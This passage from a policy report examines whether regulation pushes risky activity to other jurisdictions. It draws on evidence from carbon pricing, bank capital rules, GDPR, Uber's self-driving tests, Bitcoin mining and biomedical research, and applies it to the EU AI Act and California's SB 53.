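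Those figures give a rough leakage rate of 0.4. They are consistent with each other if the average company produces about 79 per cent of its direct emissions at home, in which case it cuts about 720,000 tonnes there and adds about 280,000 abroad. The true rate could well be lower, because the estimates come from separate regressions and 43 per cent is the top of a range. It could also be higher, because companies can outsource polluting production to suppliers. When Ben-David and colleagues counted outsourced production, the worldwide reduction fell by half, though only about 40 per cent of the companies reported those emissions, and they did so inconsistently.

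The same study tested whether strict rules at home push companies out or lax rules abroad pull them in. Ben-David and colleagues held the foreign country's policy constant and found more pollution abroad after policy at home tightened. When they reversed the test, changes in foreign policy had no detectable effect. This evidence suggests that a government that loosened its rules to attract polluters would have gained little.

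Well-governed companies exported less of their pollution than others. This gives some support, though from a very different industry, to Belrose's prediction that a rule drives out the least careful first. However, all of this evidence comes from comparing companies and countries, not from an experiment. Countries with strict environmental policy also tend to be rich and have expensive labour, so companies may leave them for other reasons. The push test partly answers this objection because it tracks changes in policy.

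### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU uses a carbon border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, to counter leakage through imports. It began as a reporting duty in October 2023 and has applied in full since 1 January 2026. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price tied to the EU's carbon price, and can deduct any carbon price paid in the country of origin. Under the timetable adopted in 2025, they start buying certificates in February 2027 for goods imported in 2026. The EU is also phasing out free allowances for the same industries and is due to finish in 2034.

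Under the EU's carbon border charge, steel made abroad for European customers bears roughly the same carbon cost as steel made in Europe, so moving the steelworks no longer avoids that cost. But the charge doesn't help a European steelmaker competing in Brazil against rivals that pay no carbon price. And because it covers mostly basic materials, a manufacturer can still buy cheap foreign steel, build a machine from it abroad and ship the machine to Europe without paying the charge. Nobody can yet say how much leakage the charge prevents, because the first payments haven't been made.

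### Banking: a third of the lending reappeared

British bank regulation provides an unusually direct estimate of a leakage rate. Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. For years the British regulator set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank and changed it over time. These requirements applied to British banks and to the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, which are separate companies. They did not apply to foreign banks' London branches, because a branch is legally part of its parent and the parent's home regulator sets its capital requirement.

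*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) compared lending by each foreign branch with changes in the capital requirements of the regulated banks it competed with. When requirements rose, the regulated banks lent less and the branches, which were not subject to those requirements, lent more. The branches' extra lending replaced about a third of the reduction.

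This happened without any bank relocating, because the branches already had staff, licences and customers in Britain, and borrowers only had to switch lenders. The estimate counts only this switching, not companies that issued bonds or borrowed directly from abroad. In the earlier worked example, where displaced work is three times as risky, a leakage rate of a third would leave the cheap and effective rule well short of backfiring, while a complete pause would almost exactly break even.

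Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* that non-banks' share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. These lenders don't take deposits and so avoid many of the rules on banks. Buchak and colleagues compared places where banks faced heavier new burdens, such as higher capital requirements and lawsuits over past mortgages, with places where the burdens were lighter. Banks retreated more where the burdens were heavier, and non-banks filled part of the gap.

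Their economic model attributes about 60 per cent of the non-banks' growth to regulation and about 30 per cent to better technology. A leakage rate would instead measure the share of the banks' lost lending that the non-banks picked up. All of the non-banks' growth could be due to a rule even if they replaced only a tenth of the lending it removed.

It's also unclear how much riskier the new lending was. Non-banks had fewer supervisors and no deposits to fall back on, but online lenders served more creditworthy borrowers than other non-banks did. They also sold most of their loans, often with federal backing, so others bore much of the risk from bad loans.

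Regulators address the branch gap through reciprocity. Under the international Basel III standards, a country can require banks to hold an extra capital buffer when credit is growing too fast. Other countries' regulators must then apply the same buffer to their own banks' loans there. If Britain sets a buffer of 2 per cent, the French regulator requires French banks to hold 2 per cent against their British loans, including those made through a London branch.

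Reciprocity is mandatory for buffers of up to 2.5 per cent and voluntary above that. It doesn't cover requirements that a regulator sets for individual banks, the kind Aiyar and colleagues studied, or lenders that no bank regulator supervises. It also depends on foreign regulators being willing to enforce another country's judgement. AI regulators have no history of cooperation comparable to that of central banks, which have worked together on capital standards since the 1980s.

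### Data protection: activity shrank

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. An American app developer with European users must therefore comply, and so must a European developer that moves to America but keeps its European users.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. The number of deals in the EU fell by about 18 per cent relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by about 40 per cent.

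This comparison is the most exposed to double counting. If investors moved money from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two counts that money twice and overstates Europe's loss. If they put it into property or left it in the bank, no technology company elsewhere gained. An American investment boom with other causes would also widen the gap. The study therefore shows that European start-ups fell behind, but not that the investment moved. It also covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

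The evidence on apps points more clearly to shrinkage. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps on Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and they found that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimate that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they would otherwise get from apps in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

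Those figures depend heavily on comparing the store before and after GDPR, because the law affected so many apps that few were left for comparison. Some of the decline may have had other causes. But a developer who withdrew an app or never wrote one did not hand the work to a less careful developer abroad, as the displacement claim would require. If customers switched to another app on the same store, its maker usually had to follow GDPR too. The law has since contributed to delays in some AI launches in Europe, which also left European users worse off without developers moving elsewhere.

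### How frontier AI compares

| Industry | Cost of moving | Share of cost due to the rule | Dependence on the regulated market | What the rule follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | High for a new plant, low if the firm has an idle one | About 1% of turnover in heavily polluting US industries | Varies; many goods can be shipped back in | The site |
| Bank lending | Low for borrowers, who can change lender | Enough to reduce lending | High, because the borrowers are local | The lender's legal form |
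| Apps and data | Low, but moving brings no escape | Heaviest for small developers | High for those with many EU users | The seller |
| Frontier AI | Low for some training runs, high for research teams | Probably small for testing and reporting, very large for a pause | High for global sellers, low for developers with few EU customers | Under the AI Act, the seller |

A frontier developer's cost of moving could resemble either the steelmaker's or that of the company with an idle refinery. A developer that already rents data centres in several countries can move a training run more easily than a manufacturer can move a plant, but it needs spare chips in the country it moves to. If chips are scarce everywhere, a run that moves abroad displaces another run, and the developer lacks the spare capacity that was the constrained Californian companies' main advantage.

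In most of these studies, regulation cost companies a small part of their budgets. The studies are therefore a reasonable guide to the effects of requiring developers to test, document and report, but a poor guide to the effects of the pauses that worried Belrose, Christiano and Bostrom. None of these laws required a whole industry to stop making its next product, and estimates from a carbon price of a few dollars can't show what a developer would do if a government banned its main line of work.

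Regulators have more influence over a company that has many customers in their market. The carbon border charge and GDPR both rely on this. A developer that sells little in the EU has less to lose by staying away, so the AI Act gives regulators less influence over how it trains its models.

The site-based pollution rules supply most of the evidence, but they are the worst match for the AI Act. A Californian refinery could avoid the carbon rule by moving out of the state and still sell petrol in California. A developer that moves its training runs from France to Texas still has to meet the AI Act's duties if it offers the model in the EU. It can avoid those duties by giving up European customers, which would cause a loss like the one in the app store.

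The British branches are the closer parallel for laws with size thresholds. A Californian AI company with revenue below SB 53's $500 million threshold is already in the market and can serve the same customers as its larger rivals, with fewer duties. Customers could switch to it without any company relocating. But SB 53's extra duties on large companies are mostly to publish and report information, which is unlikely to raise prices or slow releases enough to make many customers leave.

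## What happened when risky technology projects moved?

The studies of pollution, banking and data average over thousands of plants, loans and apps. Only a few companies build frontier models, so it also helps to look at single projects that moved after a government restricted them. Four examples are Uber's self-driving cars, Bitcoin mining, the cloning of the human insulin gene, and research on human embryonic stem cells.

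### Uber left California over a $150 permit

California adopted its first rules for testing automated cars on public roads in September 2014. To get a permit, a company had to train the person behind the wheel, test its cars in controlled conditions first, report crashes, and disclose each year how often the automation disengaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes these requirements in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

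In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that they didn't meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle because they needed constant human monitoring. The permit cost $150, according to Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017), and 20 other companies already had one. After a week of talks, the state moved to revoke the registrations of Uber's 16 cars and invited the company to apply. Uber declined and trucked its cars to Arizona the next day, as Galvan (2016) reported in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been advertising his state on Twitter as the alternative. Arizona required no application, and its only condition specific to automation was that someone, inside or outside the car, should direct its movement if necessary.

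By February 2017 Uber was carrying passengers in Tempe, near Phoenix. Some of this testing might have happened even without the dispute over California's permit. Uber had been testing in Phoenix since August 2016, according to emails described in The Hill's *Arizona governor, Uber kept self-driving car program secret*. The governor's office told ABC15, a local broadcaster, that nothing about the testing was secret. Uber declined to comment when Kokalitcheva (2016) asked, for *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, whether it had planned the Arizona expansion before the dispute. In March 2017 Uber gave in and took the Californian permit, initially for two cars. The original 16 cars stayed in Arizona, and a year later the Tempe centre had 40 cars and 254 operators.

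On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed it not to brake if braking could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. The company relied on the operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

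The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing failures. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or formal safety plan. It had disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor.

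It's harder to say whether the move caused the death. The same company ran the tests before and after the move, but under different outside supervision. California would have reviewed Uber's application and required an operator who actively monitored the car. But the permit conditions the NTSB lists don't include a second operator, and Uber had held a California permit for a year by the time of the crash. The NTSB also noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether state testing rules work.

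Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but by November 2019 the state had not tightened its rules for other companies. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. It operated under a Pennsylvania permit that the state did not require.

Most of Uber's rivals stayed in California. The number of test cars there more than doubled to 230 in the year after Uber left, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication, and by January 2019 the state had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator on board. Waymo, Google's former self-driving unit, did cut its Californian driving from 635,868 miles in 2016 to 352,544 in 2017, as the campaign group Consumer Watchdog noted in *Latest California Autonomous Vehicle "Disengagement Reports" Show Robot Cars Not Safe* (2018). But it drove 1.2 million miles there in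 2018, by its own account (2019).

Part of Waymo's dip may reflect a shift to Arizona, where it began carrying passengers without a driver in November 2017, according to CleanTechnica's *Annual Autonomous Car Disengagement Report Shows Waymo & GM Leading The Pack* (2018). Other states attracted testers by not requiring the disclosures that California does, as Claims Journal reported in *Waymo Robot Cars Need Little Human Help as GM Makes Big Leap* (2018). Still, the company that refused a permit its competitors had accepted also had a poor safety culture. That fits Belrose's prediction about which companies leave, but it is only one company.

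### Bitcoin mining left China, and some of it came back

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for energy-intensive computing moving elsewhere. Miners use specialised machines to guess a number, and the first to guess correctly receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. The Chinese region of Inner Mongolia announced a ban on mining in March 2021, citing environmental concerns. Other provinces followed in May and June, and the crackdown was national by the end of June.

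Bitcoin mining had been shifting abroad before the ban. China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. The ban therefore can't account for the whole decline since 2019.

The ban had an immediate effect all the same. The network's total computing power fell by 45 per cent between May and early July, close to the 44 per cent share that China held just before the crackdown. By late December the total had almost fully recovered, as miners shipped machines abroad and others expanded. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives each country's share of computing power:

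| Country | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| China | 0% | 21.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Canada | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Russia | 11.2% | 4.7% |

China's reported share of mining jumped from zero to 22.3 per cent in September 2021, too fast for anyone to have built hidden sites on that scale. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance locates miners by their internet addresses, and it thinks many had kept working in China behind foreign proxy servers, then grew confident enough to use local ones. The fall in total computing power suggests that most Chinese machines did stop at first, so miners probably returned covertly over the summer. Either way, China was still the world's second-largest location for mining despite a strict national ban.

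Lax rules alone did not attract the miners. Russia had abundant energy and a border with China, yet its mining shrank, possibly because its central bank was lobbying for a ban. Mining grew quickly in Kazakhstan, which then suffered power cuts, raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. In the United States, mining clustered in states with cheap electricity, some of which, such as Kentucky, offered tax breaks.

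The move appears to have made mining dirtier. De Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*, matched the Cambridge data on miners' locations to the electricity supply in each place. They estimated that mining emitted an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 558 grams in August 2021, a rise of about 17 per cent. The share of renewable electricity fell from 41.6 to 25.1 per cent. Miners had lost the hydropower of Sichuan and Yunnan, where they used to spend the wet season, and many now used old coal plants in Kazakhstan.

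A 17 per cent rise in carbon intensity increases total emissions unless electricity use falls by more than about 14 per cent. De Vries and colleagues put the Bitcoin network's demand at roughly 13 gigawatts in both May and August 2021, so on their figures China's ban probably raised emissions. The weak point is their use of August 2021, one of the two months in which the Cambridge data showed no mining in China. If some miners were hiding there, the estimate assigns their electricity to the wrong countries. The data also came from mining pools that covered only 44 per cent of the network, and de Vries and colleagues wrote only that the intensity "may have" risen.

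### Insulin researchers moved to a stricter laboratory

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. Anyone who took NIH grants had to follow them. In practice, the guidelines allowed scientists to clone human genes only in laboratories with the highest level of containment, known as P4, where they work behind airlocks and handle samples in sealed cabinets.

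Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had already put the rat insulin gene into bacteria and wanted to do the same with the human gene. The team had no P4 laboratory, so in the autumn of 1978 it took its materials to one at Porton Down, the British government's centre for defence against biological weapons. After about a month of work in protective clothing, the team found that rat DNA had contaminated its samples and that it had cloned the rat gene again (Stephen Hall, *Invisible Frontiers*, 1987).

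By then a rival group had won the race. Scientists at the City of Hope medical centre and the young company Genentech announced in September 1978 that they had produced human insulin in bacteria. They didn't need a P4 laboratory because they had built the gene chemically instead of copying it from human tissue, and the guidelines were less strict about synthetic DNA.

So the project moved overseas to comply with a safety rule, and the level of containment went up. The rule may still have helped decide who came first, as in the race model, because it slowed one team much more than the other. That probably did no harm here, because the synthetic gene contained only a known sequence, whereas regulators feared that scientists copying human DNA would pick up something dangerous along with the gene they wanted. Within a few years, the feared accidents hadn't happened and the NIH began to relax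 its guidelines.

### Stem cell research fell behind and then recovered

On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used scientific publications and citations to estimate what American researchers would have produced without the limit. Actual output was 35 to 40 per cent below that estimate, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came from scientists at elite American universities and from Americans who worked with partners abroad.

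The recovery shows how work can spread abroad without anyone emigrating, although that shortfall isn't a leakage rate. An American scientist could keep a post at home and collaborate with a foreign laboratory whose government would pay for new cell lines. The scientists best placed to do this presumably had money and contacts, whereas in the Californian carbon case the companies short of money moved production.

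Some destinations were more careful than others. Britain funded the research and required each project that used human embryos to have a licence from a national regulator, while privately funded work in the United States needed no equivalent federal licence. In South Korea, Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos. He had fabricated the results, and some of the eggs came from junior members of his team. An American scientist was a senior co-author of the 2005 paper, but nobody has shown that the American funding limit caused that collaboration.

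### What made moving easy

In each case, a suitable place to move to already existed. Uber had been testing in Phoenix for months, miners could rent space and electricity in North America, and Porton Down had a working P4 laboratory. The Californian companies had idle plants in other states, and the foreign banks had branches in London. How long each move took depended on what had to move. Uber's cars took a day, and mining took about half a year to recover. American stem cell research needed two years or more because it depended on people, funding and collaborations.

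Whether a project became less careful after moving seems to depend on why it moved. Uber was avoiding supervision and got less of it. The Harvard team lacked a suitable facility and stem cell scientists lacked money, so neither group had a reason to look for weak safety rules. An AI developer that left to avoid outside testing would resemble Uber, while one that moved a training run to get a more secure data centre would resemble the Harvard team.

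Bitcoin mining is also unusually prone to leakage. The software adjusts the difficulty of the guesses so that the network pays out rewards at a steady pace, however many machines take part. When Chinese machines stopped, every remaining miner therefore won more often, which made expanding more profitable. By contrast, when a frontier developer cancels a model, its rivals gain revenue only if they can offer its customers a good enough substitute.

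### Why the cases cannot give a leakage rate

People remember these cases because a project moved. Companies that got a permit and carried on, or quietly dropped a project, draw little attention, so the remembered cases can't show how often rules cause projects to move.

China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the case with the best data, but even those data don't give a usable rate of displacement. In May 2021 the Bitcoin network made about 160 billion billion guesses a second, of which about 70 billion billion (44 per cent) were made in China. By January 2022 China's figure had fallen to about 40 billion billion, while the figure for the rest of the world had risen from about 90 billion billion to 148 billion billion. Mining elsewhere grew by nearly twice as much as Chinese mining shrank, so much of that growth must have had other causes. These figures cannot separate it from the mining that the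 ban displaced.

A fairer test would begin with a list of rules and follow each one, whatever happened next. A partial substitute is to look at technologies that many countries restricted:

- **Heritable genome editing**, which changes the DNA of embryos and their descendants. Baylis and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited its use to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly permitted it. He Jiankui did it anyway in China in 2018, and a Chinese court jailed him for three years. No industry followed.
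- **Biological weapons**, which an international convention has banned since 1975. No country openly has a programme. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its own, and in 1979 a leak of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people.
- **Solar geoengineering**, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Few countries have banned it outright, but public opposition stopped a Harvard team from flying a test balloon in Sweden in 2021. The next year an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico with little scientific preparation. Mexico then announced a ban.

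These examples count against the idea that someone will always take up forbidden work on a large scale. Advanced research depends on skilled people, money and suppliers. These tend to cluster in a few places, and a country that welcomes an outlawed project may have none of them. Copying a finished technology is also much easier than inventing it, so a rule that slows the leaders can slow everyone else too.

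The examples also show how restrictions fail. He Jiankui and Make Sunsets were both less careful than the researchers who held back, as the displacement claim predicts, but their projects were tiny. The Soviet programme was enormous, yet outsiders could not establish its scale for years. A restriction can therefore seem successful because the people violating it have hidden their work well.

There are two further objections to using these technologies as a guide to AI. Looking only at restrictions that lasted is as selective as looking only at projects that moved. Most of the restricted technologies also offered little profit, while companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI, so the reward for evading an AI rule is far larger.

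The number of countries that share a rule also matters. A scientist who wants to edit embryos has few places to go because so many governments object. This is good evidence that a widely shared rule can hold, but weak evidence about a rule that California or the EU adopts alone.

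## Can a frontier developer escape a rule by moving?

Uber avoided California's permit requirement for self-driving cars by moving its cars to Arizona. The main AI laws work more like GDPR, which covers companies based outside the EU if they serve people there, so a developer that moves its offices but keeps the same customers usually still has to comply.

### What the laws attach to

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this includes offering it through online access, downloads, cloud services or apps that contain the model. Most providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before release.

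Under the same wording, a laboratory in Paris that sold its model only in the United States would have no duties as a model provider under the Act. A European developer therefore gains nothing by moving abroad, because it can escape these duties only by giving up European customers, which it could do without moving.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, wherever it is headquartered. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That wording would cover a Texas developer with customers in New York.

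American courts can limit a state's power to regulate activity outside its borders. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A developer would probably have to give up both its offices and its customers in California to be sure of escaping SB 53.

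Legal reach doesn't guarantee enforcement. A developer with no staff, assets or paying customers in Europe can ignore a European fine.

### Where the reach runs out

A company can train a powerful model and never release it, using it only for its own research or to write code for the next model. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, the Commission considers internal use covered if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An in-house coding model may or may not meet one of these conditions, and the Commission's interpretation doesn't bind the courts.

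This gap matters for safety because thieves can steal a model's weights, or its developer can lose control of it, before any customer uses it. SB 53 covers part of the gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Training abroad doesn't change the safety duties of a developer that sells in the EU, but it may change its copyright duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that EU copyright law may not cover training outside the EU, which gives companies a reason to train elsewhere. A recital in the Act (an explanatory, non-binding passage) says providers should respect EU copyright wherever they train. Moving a training run for this reason would cost Europe some data-centre business but wouldn't make anyone test less for dangerous capabilities.

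Yew and colleagues also describe how a company might keep an AI system outside the EU and have a person there read its output and make the decisions that affect Europeans. That could work for a firm that screens job applicants, but not for a chatbot that answers millions of Europeans a day. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act when they wrote, so most of their examples involve other laws.

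A developer can escape a rule by withdrawing fully from the market, and it can also withdraw by contract. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that, under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company whose model others build into their products remains responsible for it unless the company explicitly excludes distribution in the EU. If a European start-up uses the excluded model anyway, the start-up takes on the duties of a model provider and may have to document a training process it never saw.

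### The Brussels effect

A company that must meet EU rules in Europe may find it easiest to meet them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. The term also covers other governments copying the EU's laws. Either form would reduce displacement, because a developer that followed the same rules elsewhere would have less to gain by leaving Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, built on Bradford's work and named five conditions that make companies more likely to apply EU rules worldwide:

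- The EU market is too valuable to abandon.
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and enforce them.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or less useful.
- Making separate versions for Europe and elsewhere is expensive.

They thought the effect was likely for parts of the Act, especially for large American companies selling high-risk systems such as medical devices. They were less certain about foundation models, which the draft did not yet regulate separately. Developers of these models might follow EU requirements so that products built on them would comply by default.

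The last condition applies much more to a frontier developer's safety practices than to its product releases. A developer has one set of weights to protect, and it can't secure them for Europeans alone. If it tests a model for help with biological weapons, the results are just as useful outside Europe. A published safety framework can be read anywhere. But a developer can easily change a launch date or switch off a feature for a single country. So the safety practices that define a careful developer are the most likely to spread beyond Europe, while products may still reach Europe late.

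The most quoted recent evidence comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined disclosures by 2,973 companies. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported that 47 per cent of the companies citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in the Brussels Times, treats this as a sign that the Act's influence is spreading globally.

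Only 13 per cent of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those, or about 205 companies, cited the Act. About 96 of the 205 were based outside the EU, which is 3 per cent of the whole sample. Hajdari wrote that the companies outside the EU had no legal obligation to follow the Act, but she explains later in the same article that a foreign headquarters doesn't exempt a company. Many of them may therefore be complying with a law that covers them. Citing the Act is also weak evidence that a company has changed its testing.

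The Code of Practice is a better sign for frontier models. It is a voluntary EU document from July 2025 that providers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties. According to Hajdari, the Foundation found that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI had aligned with parts of it to keep their access to the European market.

Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* cites Peru as an exception and Canada and Brazil as having similar bills, though Canada's had lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. South Korea borrowed some of the EU's language but capped fines at about €21,000. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects governments to learn from one another's rules rather than adopt the EU's, because nobody yet knows which AI rules work best. Mutual learning may explain California's law better than imitation does. Under both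 SB 53 and the Code of Practice, developers write safety frameworks and report incidents, but SB 53 came mostly from the state's own debate over SB 1047.

### Comply, evade or leave

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game between a government and companies. The government first decides whether to make a rule. Companies then comply with the rule or evade it. If they evade it, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its reach, for instance by applying the rule to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that finds the result too costly can still leave the market.

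The developer and the government each have to guess what the other will do next. Suppose that selling in Europe earns a developer a profit of 10 before any regulatory costs. Compliance costs 2. Evasion costs 1, plus a further 5 if the government responds. The developer does better to comply if it thinks the chance of a response is above 20 per cent. It would leave only if compliance and evasion each cost more than 10. In this example, the developer may have good reason to evade the rule, but the costs are far below the level that would make it leave.

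The AI Act covered developers outside the EU from the start, so the EU's remaining choice is whether to enforce it. Early compliance has been patchy. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the summaries of training data that providers must publish. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most of the summaries it found had too little detail to be useful. The lab found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

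These are the researchers' own judgements, and they acknowledge that some of the missing summaries may not be legally required, since closely related models can share one. A summary of training data also isn't a safety test. But a provider that ignores the duty to provide one while its model remains available in Europe has evaded the rule without moving anything. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that, as of late August, the AI Office had not taken action against any company for misconduct.

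Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the near term, mainly because AI has become part of the rivalry between states. They expect governments to insist on their own rules for computing power and training data, while cooperating where they have something to gain. The rivalry also affects enforcement, because the American government has objected to EU penalties on American technology companies. If developers expect the EU to give way, they have less reason to comply or to leave.

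### What keeps developers where they are

A developer that left a jurisdiction altogether would need chips, electricity, money and staff in the new one, and customers it could serve from there. The United States is unusually well supplied with all of these. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that in March 2025 the country had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset of large AI clusters, while China had 15 per cent. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* put private American investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's.

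Most countries with lighter rules can't offer much of this. The Gulf states come closest, since they have money and energy, but they depend on American permission to import the best chips. New data centres also need power connections that can take years to arrange.

Moving between American states is much easier. Californian developers already train models elsewhere, and OpenAI's largest data-centre project is in Abilene, Texas, so the need for chips and electricity does little to keep a company in California. Its researchers are a stronger reason to stay. California refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses, so an engineer who didn't want to move to Austin could join a rival nearby. A developer that left might lose its most important researchers to competitors.

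### The cost of compliance

Estimates of the AI Act's cost to companies mostly concern smaller products. Yew and colleagues cite figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or as much as 17 per cent of development costs. For a frontier model, 17 per cent of development costs would be far more than €400,000, so the conclusion depends on which figure is used.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the hardware and energy used to train GPT-4 cost about $40 million. They expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A fixed compliance cost of €400,000 is about 1 per cent of the GPT-4 figure and 0.05 per cent of $1 billion. A compliance cost of 17 per cent would be $170 million on a $1 billion training run.

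The fixed figure is the better guide to paperwork, because a document describing a billion-dollar model doesn't take 25 times as long to write as one describing a $40 million model. Testing and security could cost much more as models become more capable, though a careful developer would pay for much of that without a law. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) makes a similar point about SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill, which applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training. A company with that much to spend on computing can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it.

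Delay could cost much more. If a new model would earn $5 billion a year, holding it back for four weeks would cost about $385 million in revenue, hundreds of times the fixed estimate. A rule's effect on the release date therefore matters more than its effect on the legal budget. So far the AI Act seems to have had little effect on release dates. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI traced most regulatory delays to GDPR. The researchers cautioned that enforcement of the AI Act could change this.

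### Threats to leave, and what happened next

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It has since opened several European offices and signed the Code of Practice.

The threat may still have had some effect. The draft that Altman criticised might have classed general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 as high-risk, and *Time* reported in June of that year that OpenAI had lobbied against this. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own, lighter duties. Many other companies and governments also pressed for changes, so nobody can tell how much difference OpenAI's warning made.

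Opponents of California's SB 1047 gave similar warnings in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that moving would achieve nothing because the bill applied to any covered company doing business in California. He added that the industry had wrongly predicted the same about the state's privacy law. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theatre.

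Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so neither side's prediction was tested. He mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

No frontier developer has announced that it is leaving California because of SB 53. OpenAI is a poor test of whether the law drives developers out, because in October 2025, as part of an agreement over its corporate restructuring, it promised the state's attorney general that it would stay.

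xAI is the closest example of a frontier developer leaving California. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, it became part of SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas. But Elon Musk had announced SpaceX's move from California in 2024 and blamed a law about schools and pupils' gender identity. He had also supported SB 1047. Having a Texan parent company doesn't exempt xAI from SB 53 while it does business in California.

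These episodes justify some scepticism about threats to leave. A company loses nothing by making one, and it benefits if legislators weaken the bill in response. But the companies that stayed faced mild laws, not SB 1047 or a pause.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

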